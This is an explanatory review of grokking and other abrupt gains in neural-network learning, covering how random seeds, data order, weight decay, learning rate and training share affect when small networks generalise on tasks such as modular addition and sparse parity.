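# How random seeds and training settings affect grokking and other abrupt gains in learning

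## Delayed generalisation, seeds and training settings

A neural network normally improves on new examples at about the same time as it learns its training examples. Sometimes, however, it fits the training data perfectly but keeps failing on new examples for thousands more training steps, then begins to answer them correctly with no change in the data or the procedure. Researchers call this delayed generalisation, or grokking. It is one of several kinds of abrupt gain in learning, in which performance stays flat for most of training and then rises over a short period.

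The seemingly incidental choice of random seed and training settings can affect whether and when a model makes an abrupt gain in learning. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. Training settings, or hyperparameters, are values that a person picks before training starts.

### Training and its settings

A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each input, it computes a score for every possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. The training loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the training examples, usually as the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A network that guesses evenly among 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7, while one that gives the right answer a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01. Accuracy, a cruder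 measure, is the share of examples on which the right answer scores highest. Held-out accuracy (also called test or validation accuracy) is that share on examples not used in training. The loss can keep falling after training accuracy reaches 100%, so the weights keep changing, and grokking happens during this period.

Gradient descent is what moves them. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew, and every step shifts the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write one step as

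θ ← (1 − λ)θ − η × (average gradient over B examples)

where θ stands for the weights. The learning rate η scales the update. The weight decay λ shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step, which favours solutions with small weights. The batch size B is the number of examples in the average. A small random batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, while a "full batch" of all the training data gives it exactly, and then one step is also one epoch, a single pass through the data. Two more settings act before the first step. The initialisation scale multiplies all the starting weights (*Grokking Explained* (2025) uses a factor of 8), and the training fraction is the share of all possible examples that goes into the training set.

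Many grokking experiments use a variant of this step, AdamW. The older optimiser Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so that weights with small and large gradients move at comparable speeds. Common software added the shrinking term to the gradient before this division, so weights with large gradients shrank less than the rest. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, which leaves the shrinking term out of the division. In the form given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the shrinking subtracts ηλθ from the weights at each step. Changing the learning rate η therefore changes the speed of the shrinking as well as the size of the gradient updates. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a common choice in this literature, a weight that receives no gradient updates loses 0.1% per step and falls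 to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, the same fall takes 10,000 steps.

### Two test tasks

Addition modulo a prime works like addition on a clock with a prime number of hours. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so an experimenter can train a network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an abstract symbol, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5. It can get the training questions right by memorising the answers, which doesn't help with the test questions, or by learning the rule.

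In sparse parity, the input is a string of random bits and the label depends on only a few of them. For example, if the second, third and sixth bits of a six-bit input are relevant, the label is 1 when an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. For 010111, the relevant bits are 1, 0 and 1, so the label is 0. The task is hard because a learner that has found two of the three positions still predicts no better than chance, since the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. With 3 relevant bits among 40, there are 9,880 possible triples, and the parity of every triple except the correct one is uncorrelated with the label.

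### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network also used in language models, to fill in missing entries in tables for operations such as modular addition and division. Their best-known run learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the held-out entries barely rose until about step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000.

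That thousandfold gap is an extreme case. To emphasise how late generalisation can begin, Power and colleagues turned weight decay off and raised the training limit to a million steps; most of their other experiments used a weight decay of 1 and a limit of 100,000 steps. On another task in the same paper, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed compared with most alternatives, and the network generalised only when the learning rate was within a range of one order of magnitude. The amount of training data mattered as much. When the training set held 25–30% of the table, each percentage point less raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so cutting it from 30% to 27% would roughly triple the time. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves were closer together. The paper that introduced grokking therefore already contained good evidence that its timing depends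 on how the network is trained.

### A circuit that grows before accuracy rises

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained what happens during the long plateau in one network by working out the algorithm in its final weights. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs, full batches and AdamW at η = 0.001 and λ = 1.

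The network does its sums with angles. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines two numbers through the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its partner for the sine, and gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). That cosine peaks when c is the right answer, since a full turn of the clock changes nothing. A single frequency would leave near ties: at k = 14 an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 against 1. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The main network used five frequencies, and their sum leaves one clear winner.

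Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they looked for it in earlier snapshots of the network. They computed the loss with only the five key frequencies kept in the output, and the loss on training data with only those five removed. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training data without using the key frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, both ordinary loss curves were flat, but removing the key frequencies hurt training performance more and more, so the network was steadily coming to rely less on stored answers and more on the general circuit. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised part, and only then did held-out loss fall sharply. The circuit had formed well before this drop, but until the memorised part was removed, it interfered with the circuit's answers on new pairs.

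This is strong evidence about one small network on one task, and four further seeds went through the same phases, though at different times after memorisation. It does not provide a forecast, because researchers must know the final frequencies before they can track them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that researchers typically derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. The account also does not explain by itself when the jump happens. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the circuit determines what the network learns, while the overall size of the weights determines when it generalises.

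Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other regularisation (any device that discourages complicated solutions), but Power and colleagues got their most famous curve without weight decay. Training length may explain part of the difference, since Nanda and colleagues normally trained for 40,000 epochs, and Power and colleagues' network had barely begun to generalise by step 100,000. However, Nanda and colleagues found no trace of the circuit forming in their run without weight decay, and they suspect that bursts of instability in the optimiser can act as regularisation in runs like Power and colleagues'.

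### Measuring a transition

In an invented example, a network is trained on addition modulo 113. Its training accuracy passes 99% at step 1,000. Its held-out accuracy stays near chance (about 1%), then passes 10% at step 9,400 and 95% at step 10,000.

- The **grokking time** is the first step at which held-out accuracy passes a stated threshold. With a threshold of 95% it is 10,000.
- The **delay** is the grokking time minus the step at which the network fitted its training data: 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000 steps.
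- **Abruptness** is how short the rise is compared with the plateau before it. Here the rise took 600 steps and the plateau 8,400, a ratio of 1 to 14.
- The **spread across seeds** needs more runs. Say that three other seeds, with all settings the same, give grokking times of 7,000 and 14,000 and one run still at chance when training stops at step 20,000. The successful runs differ by a factor of two, and the grok rate, the share of runs that generalise within the budget, is three in four.

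Papers measure the delay differently. Truong and colleagues set the held-out threshold at 90%, and Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, at 95%. The choice hardly matters when accuracy rises steeply, but it does when accuracy approaches its final value slowly. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, require 99% on the training data but only 98% on held-out data, because some of their runs hovered just above 98% for many epochs and would otherwise have been counted as grokking. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines delay as a ratio, which would be 10 in the invented run. A run can also generalise without showing the classic curve. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), 177 of 1,000 runs ended with at least 95% test accuracy, but only 105 of those also had a long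 plateau followed by a concentrated rise.

Delay, abruptness and spread can each disappear without the others. When Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 60% or more of the addition table, the delay disappeared, but training and held-out loss still fell sharply together after a plateau. They also trained a network to add five-digit numbers, using fresh random sums at every step so that it almost never saw a sum twice and had nothing to memorise. The two loss curves coincided and dropped in steps as the network learned one digit after another. With only 700 training sums, the gap between the curves returned. Delay can also occur without abruptness. If held-out accuracy in the invented run had risen evenly from step 1,000 to step 10,000, the delay would still be 9,000 steps, but the rise would be gradual. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) measures timing and sharpness separately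 by fitting the same type of curve to both training and held-out accuracy.

### Task, chance or settings

Why, then, does a given network make its jump when it does? There are three readings, and each has serious work behind it.

One view is that the transition is a property of the task. The strongest evidence for this comes from sparse parity. In theory, gradient descent on noisy data needs a minimum number of steps whatever the network, and that minimum rises steeply with the number of relevant bits. Barak and colleagues found long plateaus and sudden drops in error across many architectures, batch sizes and learning rates, always on fresh data. They also showed that networks make steady, hidden progress during the plateau, as the gradient gradually amplifies the weights on the relevant bits. However, two of their designs, wide networks whose units compute a polynomial, had no plateau,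 and their error fell from the start.

Alternatively, the transition may be a chance event within a run. The network stays in a poor solution until random noise in the updates happens to carry it over a barrier. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces the long delay and the abrupt jump by deliberately trapping a simple model. If the timing were pure luck, however, some runs should succeed almost at once, and Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million trials on sparse parity. The results of Nanda and colleagues are also hard to explain this way, because their networks grokked when trained on full batches, which produce no sampling noise, so any luck must have entered before training began.

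The remaining possibility is that poor settings cause grokking. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues mapped outcomes across learning rates and weight decays. They found grokking at settings between those that led to prompt generalisation and those that led only to memorisation, and concluded that it is an undesirable phase caused by badly tuned hyperparameters. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023), Hu, Chen and colleagues also blame poor settings for differences between seeds, which they argue need not be a feature of the task either.

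These explanations are more compatible than they seem, because each leaves room for both training settings and chance. In the noise-driven account, the escape time is random, but the logarithm of its typical value is proportional to B/η, the ratio of batch size to learning rate. In the parity experiments, the task sets a minimum amount of work, but success required that at least 20% of 25 trials solve the problem at the best of four learning rates, which leaves plenty of room for tuning and luck. Settings and chance also both mattered in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), where a tiny network learning addition modulo 10 generalised in 90% of runs at a weight decay of 0.1, in 20% with no decay, and in none at 1.0. At the two lower values, the seed determined which runs succeeded.

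## How the random seed changes the timing

A single seed usually determines the initial weights, the order of the data, and which examples go into the training set. In some networks, it also determines which units are dropped at each step. If two runs with different seeds generalise at different times, any of these could be the cause.

### Varying one choice at a time

An experimenter can separate the choices by giving each its own random number generator. Programs often draw all their random numbers from one stream, so changing one choice can change the others. A wider network, for example, uses more random numbers for its initial weights, which changes the shuffle that follows. With separate generators, the experimenter can keep the training set and batch order fixed, change only the initial weights, and measure how much the grokking time changes. A crossed design, such as training each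 of five sets of initial weights with the same five batch orders, is better still, because a slow set of weights should be slow in all five of its runs.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) paired the initial weights of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine, giving ninety new combinations, and measured how well each network generalised after a further round of training. A seed's original score barely correlated with how well its weights did with other orders (−0.12) or how well its order did with other weights (0.02). Good results depended on the particular pairing of weights and data order. However, each pairing was run only once, so some of this apparent effect may be variation between runs, since rounding error alone can make two nominally identical runs diverge.

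Researchers can also vary less between runs than they intended. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the seed set the initial weights but not the data shuffling, so all three runs in each group saw the same batches in the same order. A more consequential case involves PolyPythias, a public collection of small language models trained with different seeds. Three of its models were supposed to share a reference model's data order and differ from it only in their initial weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that they share its initial weights too. Part of the check used weights for padding symbols that never occur in the training data. Those weights receive no gradient and only shrink, so they still point in their initial direction at the end of training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence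 Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) had used runs from this collection, meant to vary data order and initial weights separately, to suggest that data order causes somewhat more variation. If its runs for initial weights were the same three models, their close agreement is what one would expect from training one model several times.

Which choice matters most depends on the task. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that initial weights and data order were equally influential. Either could change accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input by more than 90% without affecting accuracy on ordinary test data. In a solvable model from *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022), the starting point doesn't affect the delay as long as it lies above a certain value. All the randomness comes from which examples are in the training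 set, and the paper derives the exact distribution of delays from that.

Batch order can determine whether a network generalises. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a transformer on addition modulo 9,973 with only 0.3% of the possible pairs. When the examples were repeated in the same random order every epoch, the network reached 99.5% test accuracy by epoch 659. With the same initial weights and examples but a fresh shuffle every epoch, it was still at 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. Six seeds with a repeated order all generalised within 700 epochs. Each seed produced a different order, so the benefit came from the repetition rather than from one particular sequence. However, LeDoux ran the fresh shuffle with only one seed. The effect was also much smaller when data were plentiful. With 26.5% of the pairs modulo 97, repeated orders were about 20% faster.

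### A million runs on sparse parity

Barak and colleagues made the largest measurement of how timing varies by chance. In a million random trials, they recorded how long networks took to solve sparse parity, the task of finding a few relevant bits in a random string. Since the data were always fresh, the trials varied in the length of the plateau before accuracy rose.

Barak and colleagues saw no runs succeed near step zero on this task, which has 3 relevant bits among 40. The training times had a heavy upper tail, meaning that a fair number of runs took far longer than the typical one. If training were a blind search, with the network in effect trying one set of 3 bits after another, each guess would have a 1 in 9,880 chance of being right, however many had failed before it. Success would then be most likely on the first guess, and about 6.7% of runs would finish in under a tenth of the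 median time.

To find the source of the variation, they trained repeatedly from the same initial weights with newly drawn batches. Runs that shared a starting point had similar loss curves and finished at similar times, whereas different starting points gave very different times. These results don't fit blind search, in which finishing times would depend on chance guesses made during training and so would vary widely with new batches, even from the same initial weights.

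Barak and colleagues varied network width up to three million units, with 1,000 runs in each setting, and found that the solution time levelled off as width increased. In a parallel search, by contrast, a thousand units should find the answer about a thousand times sooner than one. Extra width mainly removed the very slow runs, presumably because a wide network is likely to contain at least a few units with a good starting point.

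### Progress that the loss does not show

If the networks were not searching blindly, they must have been making progress during the plateau. Barak and colleagues explain this progress through the gradient. Their explanation is easiest to follow with the bits written as +1 and −1, so that the label is the product of the relevant bits. Consider a unit that switches on when the sum of the bits is positive. The gradient for its weight on a given bit depends on the average of the label times that bit, taken over the inputs that switch the unit on. If there are k relevant bits, the label times a relevant bit is a product of k − 1 bits, because that bit cancels out, while the label times an irrelevant bit is a product of k + 1 bits. Whether the unit is on correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the gradients for the relevant weights differ slightly from the others from the first training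 step.

The difference is tiny. For an input of n bits, of which k are relevant, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), and the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1). When k is four, doubling the input length multiplies that number by about eight.

Each weight therefore moves like a random walk with a slight drift. Drift moves a relevant weight in proportion to the number of steps, while noise scatters the weights only in proportion to the square root of that number, so the drift eventually exceeds the noise. Accuracy stays at chance until the relevant weights have outgrown all the irrelevant ones, and then it rises quickly. Barak and colleagues observed this progress inside the network. They found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew during the plateau and was clearly distinguishable from noise.

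They also proved that a plateau and a sudden drop can occur without any randomness during training. They analysed an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums together and is trained by smooth, noise-free gradient descent. With three relevant bits, if the product of the three relevant initial weights is positive, the learning time lies between 1 divided by the root mean square of those weights and 1 divided by their geometric mean. If all three start at 1, learning takes 1 unit of time. If all three start at 0.1, it takes 10. To finish in 0.1 units, their root mean square would have to be at least 10, which practically never happens when the weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Slow runs are therefore fairly common and very fast ones almost impossible, as in the million trials, and here the initial weights are the only source of randomness.

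The theory covers fewer cases than the experiments. The proof for ordinary networks needs very large batches and initial weights of exactly +1 or −1, while real networks learned even from one example at a time. Barak and colleagues combined 15 network designs with 11 batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three ways of drawing the initial weights, three loss functions and nine versions of the task, for more than 13,000 combinations. All of them could solve the task at some learning rate between 0.001 and 1, nearly always after a plateau. Transformers and networks only just wide enough to represent the answer were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16. Some networks learned the rule even with 49% of the labels flipped at random, although it took them much longer.

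### Grokking as escape from a trap

Noise has the opposite role in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, where Ersoy and Wiesner borrow from the physics of chemical reactions. They describe the poor solution that traps the network as a metastable state, where every small change increases the loss.

They studied deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. Training penalised large weights, and this penalty creates the trap. In a three-layer network, giving a feature of the data a strength s in the output adds a penalty proportional to s^(2/3), which rises extremely steeply near zero. Fitting the feature at first reduces the error only in proportion to s. If a network has no trace of the feature, its total loss (error plus penalty) therefore has to rise before it can fall.

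Ersoy and Wiesner first trained a network under a penalty just strong enough to erase the weaker of two features, then lowered the penalty and continued training. The network stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the missing feature. In a variant with only 25 training examples, test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs before falling towards the training error, which looks more like grokking.

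Their theory gives the average escape time τ as

log τ = constant + (barrier height) × (batch size ÷ learning rate)

with the barrier measured in suitable units. Small batches and high learning rates make the updates noisier, so escape comes sooner. The dependence is exponential: if halving the learning rate makes the wait ten times longer, halving it again makes it a hundred times longer still. Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times at five learning rates, averaging 50 seeds at each, and a straight line fitted log τ against batch size ÷ learning rate with an R² of 0.991 (1 would be perfect).

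This good fit is weaker support than it looks. The batch size was 64 throughout, so the batch-size half of the predicted ratio went untested. With only five learning rates, other laws also fit fairly well. If escape time followed a simple power of the learning rate, the same plot would still give an R² of about 0.91. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes theoretical work in which the escape rate does follow a power law, because the noise in gradient descent grows and shrinks with the loss instead of staying constant as thermal noise does. Ersoy and Wiesner argue that this correction makes little difference near the bottom of their trap. The barrier height they inferred from the escape times is also about fifty times the lowest barrier they calculated, a gap they attribute to the network's many other dimensions.

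A larger problem is that the same network learned both features in about 10 epochs when it started from ordinary random weights. Networks that grok on modular addition also start from random weights, so the theory still needs evidence that ordinary training leads them into a similar trap.

### What the waiting times should look like

The two accounts predict different spreads across seeds. These predictions are easiest to compare using the hazard, the chance that a run which has not yet generalised will do so at the next step.

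Once a network has settled in a single trap, its chance of escaping per epoch is constant because it retains nothing from failed attempts. A network that has waited 5,000 epochs is no closer to escape than one that has just settled. The share of runs still trapped after time t is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the mean escape time. Short waits are the most common, and the standard deviation equals the mean. If the mean escape time in Ersoy and Wiesner's experiment was 5,500 epochs, about 5 of the 50 seeds should have escaped within 550 epochs, and one or two should still have been trapped when training stopped at epoch 20,000. They reported averages rather than individual waiting times, so this prediction remains open, though they must already have the data to check it.

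With steady progress, the hazard starts near zero and rises. Suppose a run needs 100 units of progress, gains 0.1 per step on average, and has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per step. The mean wait is 1,000 steps, with a standard deviation of about 160. To finish within 100 steps, the run would need 90 units from noise, which typically adds or subtracts only about 5 in that time. Differences in the initial weights widen the spread because they change how fast a run progresses or how far it has to go.

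| | Steady progress | Escape from a single trap |
|---|---|---|
| Most common waiting time | Well after the start | Soon after the network enters the trap |
| Standard deviation across runs | Can be a small fraction of the mean | About equal to the mean |
| New batches, same initial weights | Similar times | Widely scattered times |
| Full batches, with no sampling noise | The network still learns | The network stays trapped |

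In Barak and colleagues' tests on sparse parity, the lack of early successes and the effect of new batches both fit steady progress. But a late peak in the waiting times would not by itself rule out escape from traps. A network that has to escape several traps in a row rarely escapes them all quickly, so the distribution of its total waiting time also peaks late. Ersoy and Wiesner expect up to one trap for each feature the network has to learn.

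A more decisive experiment would copy a network halfway through its plateau and train each copy on different batches. If the network is making steady progress, the copies should generalise at similar times, and sooner after copying than copies made near the start of the plateau. If it is stuck in a trap, the copies' remaining waits should vary widely and be as long, on average, as those of copies made at the start. If there are several traps in a row, the expected remaining wait should drop suddenly each time the network leaves one.

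Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate would also help, since under the escape law larger batches should lengthen the wait exponentially. The parity experiments are ambiguous on this. When many labels were wrong, small batches took far more steps, contrary to the escape law, but with clean labels Barak and colleagues found that batches larger than 32 were slower.

Results on grokking itself mostly favour steady progress. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats the delay as the time that weight decay needs to shrink the weights to a threshold size. The weights shrink roughly exponentially, so the delay depends on the logarithm of how far above the threshold they start. If the squared weight size at memorisation is ten times the threshold in one run and twenty times in a run with another seed, the second run's delay should be only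 30% longer. Truong and colleagues found that delays scattered by about 20% between runs with the same settings, far below the 100% that a single trap would produce.

Kataria fitted waiting times from a large sweep of settings with a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and higher for a rising one. The estimate was 1.4, a mildly rising hazard. Unexplained differences between settings tend to lower this estimate, so the hazard probably rises more steeply within a single setting. Waiting times typically varied by just 8% between reruns that differed only in their seed. Like the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, all of these trained on full batches, and most grokked anyway. Noise-driven escape therefore cannot be the general explanation of grokking, though it may still happen in other networks.

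### When the seed matters more

The spread in timing across seeds varies a good deal between experiments. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tracked when attention patterns that let a model continue a repeated sequence formed, and found that three seeds gave nearly the same timing in each of six configurations. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), models trained with three different seeds typically learned hard tasks 300 to 3,600 steps apart, though always after the easy ones. The seed can also determine whether there is a delay at all. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on division modulo 197 and 199, with ten seeds per size, and at every size at least one seed showed no delay.

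In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) studied how the spread changes as a network moves from ordinary learning into grokking. They varied the initialisation scale, the multiplier on the starting weights, and kept the training data, network and weight decay the same. Larger initial weights made the network fit its training data long before it generalised. They counted a run as grokking if the delay between fitting and generalising was longer than the time the network took to fit the training data.

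One of their two tasks used the Ising model from physics, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. The magnets tend to line up at low temperatures and point in random directions at high ones. A small image-recognition network was trained on 300 examples to classify 16 × 16 snapshots of the grid as ordered or disordered. Grokking began at a multiplier of about 3. As Manning-Coe and colleagues raised the multiplier further, the results varied slightly more between seeds, and one seed persistently failed to grok. Final losses on this task could differ by more than 50% between seeds.

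What the networks learned also varied with the seed. With ordinary training, almost every unit in the last hidden layer tracked the energy of the grid, which depends on how many neighbouring magnets disagree. In the grokking regime, the networks from three seeds differed noticeably from this pattern, and some of their units tracked the overall balance of up and down magnets instead.

The seed mattered much less on the other task, addition modulo 113. Every run reached 100% accuracy, and the final losses were within 5% of each other. If sampling noise were the main source of variation, the addition runs should have varied more than the Ising runs, because the addition networks trained on small random batches of 64 while the Ising networks saw all 300 examples at every step. The tasks differ in many other ways, but the variation on the Ising task can't have come from the batches and most likely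 came from the initial weights. The seed that kept failing suggests the same, since the multiplier only rescales the random weights that a seed has already drawn.

This is weak evidence for a general rule that seeds have a larger effect deeper into grokking. Manning-Coe and colleagues call the increase slight, and it is based on a handful of runs. The main text gives five seeds for the Ising task and ten for addition, while the appendix gives the reverse. The failed seed may also have just been slow, since training stopped after 100,000 epochs and a run that needed 150,000 would have looked the same.

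## How training settings determine the delay

On modular arithmetic, changing the seed typically shifts the grokking time by 8–20%. Changing the weight decay or the learning rate can shift it tenfold. It can also make a run that would have generalised late do so promptly, or not at all within its training budget.

### Four outcomes on one map

Liu and colleagues trained the same network with many different settings and sorted the outcomes into four phases, based on whether and when accuracy passed 90% within 100,000 steps.

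| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% | Held-out accuracy passes 90% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Their main network is a toy model with two parts. The representation gives each number a learned position, and the decoder, a small network, computes the answer from the sum of two positions. The network learns ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, training on 45 of the 55 possible pairs. If the positions are evenly spaced along a line, 5 and 9 add up to the same point as 6 and 8, so a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. If the positions are scattered, the decoder can still memorise an answer for each training pair, but that doesn't help it with new pairs.

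The length of the delay depends on how fast the representation learns relative to the decoder. A fast decoder memorises the scattered positions before they line up. With a very slow decoder, the positions line up early, but the decoder takes a long time to learn to use them. Networks generalised soonest when the representation learned faster than the decoder, but not too much faster. Weight decay on the decoder shifts this balance by making memorisation harder. With the representation's learning rate fixed at 0.001, a fast decoder with little weight decay only memorised the training data, and one with heavy weight decay failed to fit it. Grokking appeared at settings between those that led to memorisation and those that led to prompt generalisation.

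Liu and colleagues found a similar map for a transformer learning addition modulo 53. Moderate weight decay on its decoder greatly sped up generalisation. Heavy dropout, which switches off random units at each step, eliminated the delay.

The training set must contain enough examples to determine the positions the model assigns to the numbers it adds. "Towards Understanding Grokking: An Effective Theory of Representation Learning" predicts that, in a toy addition task, training on less than about 40% of the pairs usually leaves more than one arrangement possible. Its experiments showed a sharp change at the same share. Above that share, more data leads to faster generalisation, and the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

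The borders of the map are partly set by convention. If halving all the learning rates makes every stage of training take twice as long, a run's delay could grow from 600 to 1,200 steps, moving it from comprehension to grokking even though the network learns in exactly the same way. Power and colleagues' best-known run would count as memorisation, because its held-out accuracy had barely begun to rise at step 100,000. The map is good evidence that tuning can remove the delay, but showing how much each setting contributes requires measuring the delay on a continuous scale.

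### A formula for grokking time

Kataria made such a measurement with 384 configurations of a simple network with two hidden layers. They covered two tasks (addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97), three widths, and four values each of the training share, the learning rate and the weight decay. Training diverged in 28 runs. Of the 356 that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps, and these 297 gave the formula

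grokking time ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where H is the number of units in each hidden layer, D the share of all possible examples in the training set, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. All the exponents are negative, so raising any of the four shortens the wait.

Suppose a network groks at step 10,000. Tripling its weight decay multiplies that time by 3^(−0.64) = 0.495, so it groks at about step 4,950. Raising the training share from 0.3 to 0.5 instead multiplies the time by (0.5/0.3)^(−2.04) = 0.353, which gives about step 3,530. Doubling the width reduces it only to about step 8,300. Tripling the weight decay and raising the training share together should give about step 1,750, but the actual reduction is probably smaller, since Kataria also found that weight decay matters less when data are plentiful.

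The formula's predictions are rough. It accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of grokking time, and adding interactions between settings raises this to 82%. When Kataria left out all runs at one value of a setting and predicted their grokking times from the remaining runs, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and one prediction in ten was off by a factor of 2.5 to 3.4.

Across the values in the sweep, the formula implies that changing the training share can shorten the delay 11-fold, weight decay 9-fold, the learning rate 5.5-fold and width 1.5-fold. Weight decay therefore has almost as much effect in practice as the training share, and an experimenter can change it without collecting more data. Kataria concludes from the exponents that data matter most, but an exponent gives the effect of a proportional change, and the training share has little room to change because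 it can't exceed 1.

### Is there a sharp boundary in weight decay?

Kataria also reports a sharp phase boundary at a weight decay of about 1.0, below which generalisation is suppressed "regardless of training duration". The sweep's totals contradict this. It included 192 configurations with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3. Even if all 28 diverged runs and all 59 failures were among them, 105 would still have generalised, or 64% of those that finished. Kataria repeated one configuration with a weight decay of 0.1 using five seeds, and all five runs generalised, after about 13,000 steps on average.

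The step limit can also create an apparent boundary even if the waiting time changes smoothly, because a run that has not generalised by step 150,000 may just be slow. By Kataria's formula, a network that needs 200,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1 needs 99,000 at 0.3, so the sweep would record the first run as a failure and the second as a success.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues held the overall size of a network's weights at fixed multiples of the size at which the network normally groks. Networks with larger weights still generalised, but later. Near the normal size, holding the weights 10% larger roughly doubled the wait, so a modest increase can delay grokking for longer than it is practical to train.

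The apparent weight-decay boundary also varies greatly between networks. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, put it at about 0.016 for a small transformer and 0.051 for a simpler feed-forward network, both far below 1.0. The transformer's grokking time fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2. At 10, all its attention heads collapsed into the same pattern. Too much weight decay can therefore prevent learning, as can too little, and neither limit is universal.

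Kataria's figures for variation between seeds also contain an error. The paper gives the largest standard deviation among ten repeated configurations as 18% of the mean, for a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001. The table of the ten doesn't include that configuration, but it does include one with a mean of 350 steps and a standard deviation of 238, or 68%, so the error is more than a misprinted percentage. Only four of five seeds generalised in that configuration, and the large deviation may come from a single slow run, since grokking times of 200, 200, 300 and 700 steps would give the same mean and standard deviation. The median variation of 8% still stands, because one extreme value hardly affects a median. But the outlying configuration had a weight decay of 3, well above the supposed boundary, where generalisation should have been most reliable.

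### Shrinking weights as a clock

Kataria's formula describes a pattern without deriving it. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from a mechanism. They assume that a network which has memorised its training set has large weights, and that the general solution has small ones. Once the network fits the training data, its gradient is close to zero and weight decay does most of the work, multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. The delay is the time this takes to bring the weights down to the size of the general solution:

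delay ≈ (1/ηλ) × log(V_mem/V_post)

Here V is the sum of the squared weights, measured at memorisation and again after grokking. The law holds up to a constant factor. If V has to fall to a tenth of its value and ηλ is 0.001, the law gives a delay of ln(10)/0.001 ≈ 2,300 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay to about 4,600 steps.

Some results clearly support the mechanism. V fell almost perfectly exponentially after memorisation. On sparse parity, where the weights ended up larger than when the network fitted its data, all 15 runs generalised without a delay, as the law requires. In a later paper on the same idea, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong and colleagues set the constants from one combination of settings and predicted the delay in 26 runs with other combinations. The average error was 18%, and the delays differed by a factor of up to 41.

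The law predicts the delay less accurately when the task changes. The delay was about 3.5 times as long on multiplication modulo 97 as on addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger weights the network needed to memorise the multiplication table. But V had to fall by a factor of 24 for multiplication and 14 for addition, and the logarithms of these numbers differ by only about 20%. Something other than how far the weights had to shrink must account for most of the extra delay.

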